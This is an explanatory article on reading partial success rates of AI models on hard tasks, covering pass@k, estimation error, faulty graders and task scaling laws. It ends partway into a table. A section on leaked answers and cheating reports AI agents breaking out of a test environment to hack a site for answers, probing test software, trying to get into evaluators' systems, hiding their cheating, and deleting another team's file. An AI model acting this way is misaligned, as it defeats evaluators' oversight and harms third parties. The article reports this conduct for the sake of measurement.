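# How to interpret partial success rates on hard tasks when forecasting AI capability thresholds from scaling

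## What does it mean for a model to succeed some of the time?

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to write text one small piece at a time. Researchers measure what a model can do by giving it tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and counting its successes. On the hardest tasks, the count is often low but not zero. The model may succeed in a few of a hundred attempts at one task, or solve a few tasks in a set of a hundred.

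A model that scores 10% on a set of hard tasks is rarely much use for that kind of work. Companies, governments and safety researchers still watch such scores closely, because new models tend to be larger and better trained, and a score of 10% this year could be the start of a climb to 90%. Whether that climb happens depends a good deal on what the 10% measures.

### Why one prompt produces many answers

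At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. The software running the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Because of this random drawing, called sampling, the same model can answer the same prompt correctly on one attempt and wrongly on another.

A small difference early in an attempt can decide whether it succeeds. Suppose a proof works only if it opens with one particular construction, and the model has a one in ten chance of choosing that opening. If the model always completes the proof after the right opening and never recovers from a wrong one, it will prove the theorem in about one attempt in ten, even though the model is the same in every attempt.

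Agents, meaning models that act through tools such as a browser or a code editor, face further sources of chance. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, mention ambiguous requests and incomplete information about the environment alongside the model's own randomness. They treat each attempt at a task as the toss of a weighted coin, with a fixed probability of success that nobody knows exactly. This per-task success rate is the chance that a given model succeeds in one attempt at a given task. The rate for the same task may be higher with a different model, or with the same model given better tools or a more lenient grader.

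### Three quantities that all appear as "10%"

When a developer announces that a model "scored 10%", the number may be a per-task success rate, meaning that the model succeeded in, for example, ten out of a hundred runs on one task.

More often, a success rate is the share of different tasks the model solved, such as ten out of a hundred. Most scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, are of this kind. Researchers use "pass@1" to mean the average success rate when the model gets one attempt at each task.

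The number can also be partial credit, a score for completing some steps of a task without finishing it. A model that completes the first of ten equal steps on every task and then always stalls scores 10% in partial credit, but it would not finish a single task even with a thousand more attempts. All-or-nothing scores can miss progress that partial credit registers, which may explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly. However, as CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, points out in an explainer, nearly finishing a task is usually worth little more in practice than failing completely.

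An average success rate can also differ from the success rate on every task it covers. Milletarì and Kundu give the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% of the time on another, where the easier task comes up in a quarter of cases. The average is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8, or 35%, but the agent doesn't have a 35% chance of success on either task.

### Two models with the same score

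Two models can both score 10% on the same set of 100 tasks in different ways. A narrow model solves the same ten tasks every time and never solves the other ninety, while an erratic model has a 10% chance of solving each task. After a single pass through the tasks, you couldn't tell from their scores which was which.

Researchers use pass@k to mean the score a model gets when it has k attempts at each task and a task counts as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. With ten attempts, the narrow model still solves ten tasks. The erratic model's chance of failing a task ten times in a row is 0.9 to the tenth power, about 0.35, so it solves about 65 of the hundred. In general, if a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and pass@k is the average of that chance over all the tasks.

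| Attempts per task | Narrow model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 19% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 50 | 10% | over 99% |

These two models are the extremes: if attempts are independent, any model with a pass@1 of 10% has a pass@10 between 10% and 65%, and the more its successes cluster on a few tasks, the closer its pass@10 is to 10%. Clustering also lowers pass@10 in milder cases. With ten attempts per task, the agent in Milletarì and Kundu's example would reach 92%, while an agent with a 35% chance on every task would reach 99%.

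Running the tasks a second time is enough to give a rough idea of where a model lies between narrow and erratic. The narrow model solves the same ten tasks on both passes, while the erratic model solves only one task on both passes, on average. The expected share of tasks solved on both passes equals the square of the average success rate plus the variance of the success rates across tasks, so the overlap reflects how much those rates vary, which pass@1 does not show.

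Results on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 48 very difficult mathematics problems, look closer to the narrow end. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken, solved 15 of the problems. All earlier models together had solved 13, and GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those. If it had the same 31% chance of solving every problem, the expected overlap would have been four. Because this compares different models, it is better evidence that some problems are easier for models in general than that one model would solve the same problems on repeat runs.

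The narrow model and the erratic model call for different forecasts. The erratic model can already solve every task in the set some of the time, so the open question is how quickly its success rate of one in ten will rise. Meanwhile, users who can easily check its answers can keep the correct ones, and developers can train the next version on them. For the narrow model, the ten solved tasks are weak evidence about the other ninety. Some of the ninety may be only slightly too hard and others far beyond the model's ability, so a forecaster would need to know how earlier models had progressed through the set before saying much about the next one. But somebody who needs only the ten solved tasks can rely on the narrow model today, whereas the erratic model isn't dependable on any task.

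### The case of OpenAI's 372 problems

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published a large batch of mathematics by a model it had not released. *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that the batch contained 722 manuscripts in 372 sets of related results, and that the model had attempted approximately 4,000 research problems. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9.3%, but this does not show that the model has roughly a one in ten chance of solving a research problem.

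The 9.3% figure includes some partial credit. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, and that the model solved special cases in another 27%. Full solutions alone come to about 5.9% of the problems attempted. The line between full and partial solutions can be blurry. For example, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. This is a complete theorem, but only part of the way to the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2.

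It also matters what counted as an attempt, because a success from a single prompt is very different evidence about a model from a success by thousands of agents working together. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The success rate is thus close to a pass@1, although three hours is enough for a model to try and abandon several approaches before it answers. Leech and colleagues note that the zeta function proof did not come from the standard procedure, and they suspect that it took far more computation. OpenAI's earlier solution of the Navier–Stokes problem was even further from a single attempt. It took 10,000 agents working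 together, at a cost of millions of dollars, according to the Scientific American report in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

The 9.3% success rate tells us almost nothing about how repeated attempts at a single problem would turn out. If OpenAI's model were narrow, always solving certain problems and never the others, a second pass over the same 4,000 problems would produce the same 372 results. If it had a 9.3% chance on every problem, a second pass would also produce about 372 results, but only about 35 would be for problems solved in the first pass, and ten passes would solve nearly 2,500 different problems. Neither extreme is plausible. Research problems differ enormously in difficulty, which suggests that the model is closer to the narrow extreme, but only repeated runs on the same problems could show how close.

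The October release does give a denominator, the number of problems attempted. Two months earlier, OpenAI had published solutions to ten problems, at a claimed cost of less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, remarked at the time that there was no news on how many other problems OpenAI had spent the same money on without solving them. The announcement would have been the same whether OpenAI had tried twenty problems or ten thousand. Even when the denominator is known, the success rate depends on which problems were chosen. Leech and colleagues compare the October rate with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement, but the difference is evidence about the method or the model only if the two lists of problems were about equally hard.

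### What changes from one model to the next

Scaling a model means increasing its number of parameters, its training data or the computation used for it. Parameters are the billions or trillions of numbers inside the model that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. They start out random, and training adjusts them so that the model produces the desired outputs more often.

Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Loss is the model's average prediction error, calculated as the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Later training is everything that follows pre-training. It includes fine-tuning on examples of good work and reinforcement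 learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure makes successful kinds of attempt more likely.

As developers scale up pre-training, loss falls smoothly and predictably. Performance on individual tasks changes less evenly, according to CSET's explainer. This is awkward for forecasters, because they can predict loss well, but most people want to know about task performance.

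A capability threshold is a level of performance, chosen in advance, at which a model counts as useful, or as dangerous enough to need safeguards. An example is "solves 80% of these programming jobs at the first attempt". The threshold has to specify both what is measured and the number of attempts. The erratic model, for instance, clears a 50% threshold at pass@10 but falls far short of it at pass@1.

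### From "sometimes" to "often"

We can infer from a model's occasional successes that a scaled-up model will succeed often only if the successes are real, the success rate keeps rising as developers scale the model, it rises fast enough, and it reaches a usable level. A forecaster who is 80% confident of each condition, given the ones before it, should be only 41% confident of the conclusion.

A grader may accept a wrong answer, or the model may have seen the answer during training. A low success rate measured from few attempts also has a wide margin of error. OpenAI's mathematics results hold up well against these concerns. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks the logic, and that within days of the release three had been withdrawn and 14 repaired. Memorised answers do not seem to explain the FrontierMath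 score either. Epoch AI had withheld 20 of the 48 problems from OpenAI, and GPT-5.2 Pro solved half of those, compared with 18% of the 28 problems OpenAI could access.

A success rate can be real and still not rise with scale. A model that guesses blindly among ten answer options is right 10% of the time, and a larger model that also guesses blindly does no better. The narrow model poses a different problem, because the forecast has to cover the ninety tasks it hasn't solved, and there are no successes on those tasks to extrapolate from.

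A score can rise steadily with computation but still rise slowly. Suppose that each doubling of computation adds two percentage points to a score of 10%. Reaching 50% would take twenty doublings, which is about a millionfold increase in computation. A forecast that omits the slope may be right that models will reach 50% but useless for estimating when.

A 50% success rate may be ample where a computer can easily check every answer, but far too low where an error does serious harm or is hard to notice. Test tasks also differ from the work they represent. In its explainer, CSET warns that predicting real-world impact may be even harder than predicting benchmark results. It cites a RAND Corporation trial that tested whether the language models of the time gave any real help in planning biological weapons attacks. Groups of researchers, some with access to a model, spent hundreds of hours devising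 and scoring plans. CSET doubts that anyone could easily devise a smooth, simple measure to predict the result of such a trial for future models.

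## How is a small success rate measured, and what can make it wrong?

A model that fails a task 100 times in a row may still have a success rate of 3%. At that rate, the chance of 100 straight failures is 0.97 to the hundredth power, or about 5%, which is the usual cut-off for ruling a value out. More generally, n failures and no successes are consistent with any rate up to about 3/n. To show that a model succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator would need about 3,000 straight failures.

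One success in 100 attempts gives an estimated success rate of 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. A model with a true rate at the top of that range would have only a 2.5% chance of one or fewer successes in 100 attempts, and a model at the bottom would have only a 2.5% chance of at least one. The result is therefore consistent with a model that needs about 20 attempts per success and with one that needs about 4,000.

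When successes are rare, precision depends almost entirely on how many successes the evaluator has seen. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is roughly the estimated rate divided by the square root of the number of successes. Measuring a rate to within about a tenth of its value takes around 100 successes, or about 10,000 attempts if the true rate is 1%.

Trends across models are even harder to detect. Suppose an older model succeeds once in 100 attempts and a newer one succeeds four times in 100. The measured success rate has quadrupled, but if both models had the same true success rate, their five successes would split at least this unevenly 37% of the time.

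Extra attempts are cheap when a model answers short questions but very expensive when it does research. OpenAI gave an upper limit of $2,000 for each of its ten earlier mathematics solutions. At that price, 100 attempts at one problem would cost $200,000, and if only one succeeded, the true success rate would still be uncertain by a factor of about 200.

### More attempts or more tasks

Evaluators usually spread their attempts over many tasks, and the score then has two sources of chance error. The model may have been lucky on these particular runs, and the evaluator may have happened to pick easy tasks. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two in what they call a hierarchical framework. If an evaluator draws M tasks at random from some larger population of tasks and runs each one N times, the variance of the average score is

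τ²/M + E[p(1 − p)]/(MN)

where p is the success rate on a task, τ² is the variance of p across tasks, and E means the average over tasks. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression. Extra attempts shrink only the second term, while extra tasks shrink both.

The narrow and erratic models both score 10% on 100 tasks, and with one attempt per task, the standard error is three percentage points for each. With 100 attempts per task, it falls to 0.3 points for the erratic model, whose success rate is the same on every task. It stays at three points for the narrow model, because rerunning the same ten solvable tasks adds no information about how common solvable tasks are.

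Treating repeated runs of the same task as independent evidence makes a success rate look more precise than it is. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each and got an average score of 48%. Pooling all 400 runs gave a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct figure was 7.3 points, nearly three times as large. Adding more runs of the same 20 tasks shrank the pooled error further.

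An evaluator who cares only about the tasks in the benchmark can drop the first term. Forecasters usually need it because they want to know about the kind of work the benchmark is meant to represent. Even the full formula then understates the uncertainty, because it assumes the tasks were selected at random, and benchmark designers tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade, interesting or hard.

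### Estimating pass@k

Suppose an evaluator has run a task n times and seen c successes, and wants to know the chance of at least one success in k attempts. The standard estimator is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no success, so the estimator gives the share that contain at least one. It is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated evaluations equals the true value.

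Putting the observed success rate c/n into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k underestimates pass@k on average, and the error can be large when n is small. For a task with a true success rate of 5%, the true pass@10 is 40%, but an evaluator who makes ten attempts and uses this method will get 28% on average. Many such evaluations produce no successes and give an estimate of zero. One success in ten gives an estimate of 65%, which is too low to balance those zeros.

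Unbiased estimates can still be very imprecise. One success in 100 attempts gives an estimated pass@10 of 10%, but the confidence interval for the underlying rate corresponds to a pass@10 between 0.3% and 43%. With no successes, the estimate is zero for every k. Milletarì and Kundu warn that the standard error is then also zero if it is calculated the usual way, by putting the observed rate into the variance formula. A chart would show no error bar, even though the model may be able to solve the task once in 50 attempts.

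### Sampling until something succeeds

An evaluator can keep sampling answers until the model succeeds, instead of fixing the number of attempts in advance. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced a method of this kind, called PassUntil, in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. The evaluator samples answers until a chosen number, r, have passed. If that takes K attempts in total, the estimated success rate is r/K. Easy tasks finish after a few attempts, so most of the computation goes to the hard ones.

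Hu and colleagues trained two series of small language models, from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and gave them up to 100,000 attempts at each question. They found success rates of around 1 in 100,000 in small models that would score zero under ordinary testing. The rates rose steadily as the models got larger. Researchers had cited one of the tasks, naming a film from a string of emoji, as an example of an ability that appears suddenly in larger models. Even the largest model in the study succeeded at it only about once in 400 attempts.

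This shows that a score of zero often reflects how few attempts an evaluator made, but more attempts don't always produce a success. On three of eight tasks that tested whether models could pick up unusual patterns from examples, some of the smallest models never succeeded, even with 100,000 attempts per question.

The estimate r/K is also biased upward, although Hu and colleagues prove that it is the maximum likelihood estimate, the rate under which the observed result was most probable. They set r to 1 or 2 to save computation. With a true rate of 1%, stopping at the first success gives an average estimate of about 4.6%, because lucky early successes produce very high values. Stopping at the second gives about 1.9%. The alternative formula (r − 1)/(K − 1) removes the bias if r is at least 2. An error of this size matters little for a trend that spans several powers of ten, such as the ones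 Hu and colleagues used for forecasting, but it matters a lot when estimating a single rate.

### Why repeated attempts follow two laws

On a single task, the chance that k attempts all fail, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially with k: if p is 10%, each further attempt removes a tenth of the remaining chance of failure. But when researchers gave models many attempts at whole sets of mathematics problems, they found that the average failure rate fell much more slowly. It followed a power law, meaning that it was proportional to k^(−b) for some constant b. (Strictly, the power law applies to the negative logarithm of pass@k, which is almost equal to the failure rate once failures are rare.)

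Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that the two laws are compatible if many tasks have success rates near zero. The table compares two imaginary models that both have an average success rate of 10%. The first has a 10% success rate on every task. The second has rates that follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.3 and 2.7, so they vary widely and many are close to zero.

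| Attempts per task | Unsolved, same rate on every task | Unsolved, widely varying rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 32% |
| 1,000 | effectively none | 16% |

In the last column, each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves the share of unsolved tasks, even though each task's chance of remaining unsolved still falls exponentially. The easy tasks are solved quickly. After 100 attempts, the unsolved tasks are mostly ones with a success rate below about 1 in 100, and after 1,000 attempts, mostly ones with a rate below about 1 in 1,000. The average failure rate after k attempts therefore depends on how many tasks have success rates below about 1/k.

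The exponent b comes from the shape of the distribution near zero. Let f(p) be the density of success rates across tasks, so that the average failure rate after k attempts is the integral of (1 − p)^k f(p) over all values of p. When k is large, only small values of p contribute, and for those (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−pk). Now assume that near zero the density behaves like A·p^(b−1), for some constants A and b. Substituting u = pk gives

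∫ A p^(b−1) e^(−pk) dp = A k^(−b) ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = A Γ(b) k^(−b)

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a number that does not depend on k. The average failure rate is thus a power law with exponent b. If success rates are spread evenly near zero, b is 1, and doubling the attempts halves the failures. In the table b is 0.3, because the density near zero behaves like p^(−0.7), and halving the failures takes ten times as many attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions: if the average follows a power law, the density near zero must have this shape.

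The explanation fits data from Pythia, a family of small open models, on 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. As attempts increased, the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, while the average failure rate fell as a power law. Success rates on individual problems clustered near zero, as the explanation requires.

A power law can't continue forever on a real benchmark if the model can never solve some of the tasks. Those tasks put a floor under the failure rate, and the curve flattens as it nears that floor. The narrow model is the extreme case, with a floor at 90%. It takes at least hundreds of thousands of attempts to distinguish a task with a success rate of exactly zero from one with a rate of one in a million.

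### Predicting the result of attempts nobody has made

The unbiased estimator works only when k is no larger than the number of attempts. To estimate pass@1,000 from 20 attempts per task, a researcher has to extrapolate. The most common method is to plot the failure rate against k on logarithmic scales, fit a straight line and extend it.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found several faults in this method. Ordinary regression ignores that the points on the line have related errors, because they all come from the same attempts, and that some points are much less certain than others. The benchmark also may not follow a power law. Even if it does, the law holds only for large k, and a researcher on a small budget can measure only small k.

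The last fault can make a forecast badly wrong. Suppose a benchmark's true failure rate after k attempts is 0.8/k + 0.1/k^0.2. The first term is larger for the first few attempts, and the second is larger later. Extending a straight line on log-log axes through the failure rates at one attempt (90%) and ten attempts (14%) gives a forecast of 0.4% of tasks unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The true figure is 2.6%, about seven times as high.

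Kazdan and colleagues instead model how success rates vary across tasks with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves with two parameters. They choose the parameters that make the observed success counts most likely. A task with no successes in 20 attempts then counts as evidence of a low rate, not a rate of exactly zero. Schaeffer and colleagues had also fitted a distribution, but they sorted the observed rates into bins to do it. Kazdan and colleagues show with simulated data that binning makes the tasks look harder than they are.

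They also give each new attempt to whichever task currently looks hardest, because running an easy task again does little to improve a prediction about large k. Their analysis of a simpler estimator supports this choice. For that estimator, the ideal number of attempts at a task is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p)^(2k−1), which is largest when the task's success rate p is 1/(2k). To predict pass@100, for example, a researcher should run the most attempts on tasks with success rates around 0.5%.

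Kazdan and colleagues gave each method 10,000 attempts in total for a whole benchmark and compared its predictions with results from 10,000 attempts per task. The new method predicted more accurately than the older ones, but on real data they could not isolate how much the choice of tasks had contributed.

The method assumes that the model has some chance of solving every task, which a small number of attempts can't test. The fitted beta distribution doesn't allow for a group of tasks with a success rate of exactly zero, so the predicted share of tasks solved always approaches 100% as attempts increase. Even if a third of the tasks were impossible for the model, the forecast would be that it solves nearly all the tasks given enough attempts. The method also assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't apply to agents that learn from earlier failures.

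### Guesses and faulty graders

We have assumed so far that every recorded success is real, but when the true success rate is low, a few false successes can outnumber the real ones.

Guessing is the easiest source of error to calculate. On a question with four answer options, a blind guesser has a pass@10 of 94%. Even if the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 1,000 blind guesses will include the right one 63% of the time. Hu and colleagues restricted PassUntil to tasks where guessing scores zero. They also removed films from the emoji task if their titles were common words, such as "It", since a model could produce those by accident.

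Grading errors can also inflate a small success rate. Suppose a model succeeds in 0.5% of attempts at a task, and an automated checker passes every success but also wrongly passes 1% of failures. Out of 100,000 attempts, the checker passes the 500 real successes and 995 of the 99,500 failures. The measured success rate is about 1.5%, three times the true rate, and two thirds of the passes are spurious.

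The same checker would barely distort a high score. If the model truly succeeded half the time, only 1% of the passes would be false. So a checker that has worked well on easy benchmarks may be useless on hard ones, even with the same error rate.

Spurious passes also distort trends. If the next model doubles the true rate from 0.5% to 1% while the spurious rate stays at about 1%, the measured rate rises only from 1.5% to 2%, so improvement looks slower than it is. If the next model is instead better at producing wrong answers that look right, the measured rate can rise even if the true rate does not.

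Repeated attempts make a checker's false positives a bigger problem. On a task that the model can never solve, a checker that passes 1% of failed attempts will pass at least one of 100 attempts 63% of the time. A model can therefore get a high pass@100 from a weak checker without solving any of the tasks.

An evaluator can correct for false passes if they know the false pass rate f, which is the share of failures that the checker passes. If the checker never rejects a real success, the true success rate is (m − f)/(1 − f), where m is the measured rate. But f needs to be known very precisely. If the measured rate is 1.5%, the true rate is about 1% when f is 0.5% and zero when f is 1.5%. Reading the passes by hand is usually better, and this is easier when the success rate is low because there are few passes to read.

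### Code that passes its tests

A solution can pass a sound test and still fall short of the standard people care about. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and it grades a model's code by running tests on it. The evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 code changes written by AI agents and judge whether they would accept each one. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

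That figure already allows for how strict the maintainers were. METR mixed in human-written changes that the projects had originally accepted, without telling the maintainers which were which. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. After this adjustment, the automated scores were still 24 percentage points higher on average.

Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, so they were false successes in the ordinary sense. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Whether those count as successes depends on the threshold being forecast. A model will reach the threshold "writes code that passes tests" before it reaches "writes code that maintainers accept".

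METR also found that the acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points per year more slowly than the automated score. If this is right, a forecast based on the automated score would be too early as well as too high. But METR considers the evidence weak, and the difference mostly disappears when the analysis includes only models that were the best available at their release. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year old. METR also does not call the gap a limit on what the agents can do, because they had only one attempt, while a human developer would normally get to revise rejected code.

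### Leaked answers and cheating

A model can also pass because it memorised a published solution during training or found one during the test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task using information it wasn't meant to have and wouldn't have in the realistic situation the test imitates.

Some agents go further and attack the test itself. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

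Cheating can inflate scores by a large amount. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark and checked how they had passed. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so 37% of the passes involved cheating.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated system. AISI reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic did so in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). They searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the exercise, or probed the testing software for the answer.

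These are rates of attempted cheating, and AISI reviews transcripts by hand so that successful cheating doesn't inflate its published results. In one case, AISI had set up a task wrongly, so nobody could solve it. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The honest success rate was zero, so any pass would have been false. Very hard tasks may be similar, since a model that can't find an honest solution has more time to find a way to cheat.

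Asking a model whether it cheated doesn't reliably reveal cheating. AISI found that models didn't consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. More capable models did not cheat more often in AISI's tests, which suggests that cheating depends a good deal on how developers train them.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Its figures from December 2026 show how much models differ. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test covers 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one example, an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another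 team was still using.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceX) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

The first and third rates come directly from Gray Swan, and the other three from InternetUA. A forecaster can't subtract them from a benchmark score, because they come from different tasks and include cheating that wouldn't fool a grader. But they are large compared with the success rates discussed here. If a model honestly solves 1% of a set of hard tasks and cheats its way past the grader on another 4%, its measured score is 5%, and four out of five passes are false. A difference between two such models' scores could mostly reflect how often each one cheats.

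### False failures

Errors can also make a model look weaker than it is, for example when a grader rejects correct work. Coding benchmarks often reuse tests that developers wrote to check one particular change, and such tests can fail a different solution that works just as well, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*. In METR's study of SWE-bench Verified, maintainers reviewed code that the grader had rejected on 27 of the problems and found a valid solution for only one of them. With so few cases, this result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 19%.

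At low success rates, wrongly rejecting good work distorts the measured rate less than wrongly accepting bad work. If the true rate is 0.5%, a checker that rejects half of all successes gives a measured rate of 0.25%, while one that accepts just 1% of failures gives about 1.5%. But wrong rejections can limit the maximum benchmark score if they are concentrated on certain tasks. If the tests for 10% of the tasks accept only the original solution, a perfect model may never score above 90%.

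The test setup can cause false failures that no grader would catch. Elicitation means the prompts, tools, token budget and fine-tuning that evaluators use to draw out what a model can do. The token budget limits how much a model may write in one attempt, so a model that needs 50,000 tokens to complete a proof will never complete it under a limit of 20,000. Its measured rate will be zero, and repeating the test will only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong number. A model without a code interpreter may fail a calculation it could easily have programmed, and an unclear prompt may lead it to solve the wrong problem.

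The measured success rate also depends on how the software picks tokens. Many evaluations take only the model's most likely answer. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 30% and one wrong answer a probability of 40%, it will get the question wrong every time. With random sampling, it would be right in about three attempts out of ten.

Better elicitation can greatly raise a low score on a task with many steps. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 80% of the time finishes the task in about 1% of attempts. If a better prompt or tool raises the rate for each step to 90%, the agent finishes in about 12% of attempts. This example is hypothetical, and real gains depend on the model and the task. METR thinks it likely that better prompting would fix many of the quality problems that its maintainers found, but its study did not test this.

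Milletarì and Kundu compared an open model, Qwen-3.8-27b, with a version fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, on 507 business tasks in areas such as banking and insurance. The fine-tuned version had a higher average success rate in all five areas, by between 4 percentage points in retail and 14.5 in banking support. With 20 attempts per task, however, the two versions solved almost the same share of the tasks, so most of the gain came from tasks that the original model could already solve some of the time. Both versions failed every attempt on 35 tasks.

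The original model scored between 46% and 64% in the five areas, so these results are weak evidence of how far a score of 1% could rise. Fine-tuning can also teach a model new skills, in which case part of the gain is ability the model didn't have when it was first measured. A model might also deliberately perform below its ability, and extra attempts or better tools might not reveal this.

Forecasts from scaling compare several models, so a change in the test setup between them can look like a change in ability. Evaluators often give newer models larger token budgets and better tools, and part of the rise in scores then comes from the setup. Rerunning the older model under the new conditions shows how large that part is.

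## What curve does success follow as a model is scaled up?

Loss falls smoothly with scale, so with a few assumptions, a forecaster can use it to predict the success rate on a task. The resulting formula is called the task scaling law. Under this law, a model that succeeds in 0.1% of attempts will reach 50% if it grows enough, but how much it must grow depends on a number that the forecaster can't work out from a single success rate.

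### From loss to success

Hu and colleagues, who introduced PassUntil, derived the law from an older one about loss. When researchers train models of different sizes in the same way, the loss is close to

L = cN^(−a) + L₀

where N is the number of parameters and c and a are positive constants. L₀ is the irreducible loss, the error that remains however large the model becomes, because text is never entirely predictable.

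The derivation assumes that the loss on each token of a correct answer follows a law of this form. Since the loss on a token is −ln q, the token's probability q equals e^(−loss). To produce the answer, the model has to choose every one of its tokens, and the chance of that is the product of the separate probabilities. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the success rate P is e to the power of minus the total loss on the answer. If the irreducible loss is zero and a is the same for every token, then

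P = exp(−cN^(−a))

where c is now the sum of the constants for the individual tokens. Taking logarithms twice gives

ln(−ln P) = ln c − a ln N

On a chart of ln(−ln P) against ln N, this is a straight line that falls as the model improves. The constant a is the line's steepness, or slope for short.

Suppose an answer is 100 tokens long and a model gives each correct token a probability of 93.3%. It will get the whole answer right in only 0.1% of attempts. A larger model with a tenth of the loss gives each correct token a probability of 99.3% and gets the whole answer right half the time.

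### What the derivation assumes

The law requires one correct answer that is much more likely than any other. Few hard tasks are like this, since a working program or a valid proof can take many forms. Even a single string of text can be split into tokens in several ways. Hu and colleagues therefore measure success by sampling answers rather than calculating it from token probabilities. The law is then a guess about the shape of the measured curve, and experiments have to test it.

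For the success rate to approach 100%, the irreducible loss on the correct answer also has to be zero. For example, an irreducible loss of just 0.02 on each of 50 tokens adds up to 1, which limits success to e^(−1), or about 37%, at any scale. A forecaster who left out this term would wrongly predict that the model eventually passes 50%.

In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested a version of the law that allows for a ceiling. They used Pythia models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters and 128 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. At one attempt per problem, the best fit had an irreducible term of about 2, which implies a ceiling of roughly 13%. But the ceiling can't be a property of the problems, because GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K in 2023, though its training data included some GSM8K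 training problems. The ceiling may come from the data and methods used to train Pythia, or the curve may have been hard to fit. Either way, a ceiling estimated from one family of models is poor evidence about another.

The ceiling also depended on the number of attempts, and had disappeared by about 100 attempts per problem. The slope with respect to computation rose from 0.12 for pass@1 to 0.38 for pass@10,000, so a forecaster can't apply the pass@10,000 slope to pass@1.

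Finally, the loss has to fall equally fast on every token, or the line bends.

### Why the slope matters more than the starting rate

If a model solves a task in 0.1% of attempts, −ln P, which equals cN^(−a), is 6.91. To reach a 50% success rate, it has to fall to 0.69, a factor of 9.97, so the number of parameters N has to grow by a factor of 9.97^(1/a). That is about 2,100 times as many parameters if the slope a is 0.3, and about 98,000 times as many if it is 0.2.

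| Rise in success rate | Growth needed, slope 0.2 | Growth needed, slope 0.3 | Growth needed, slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
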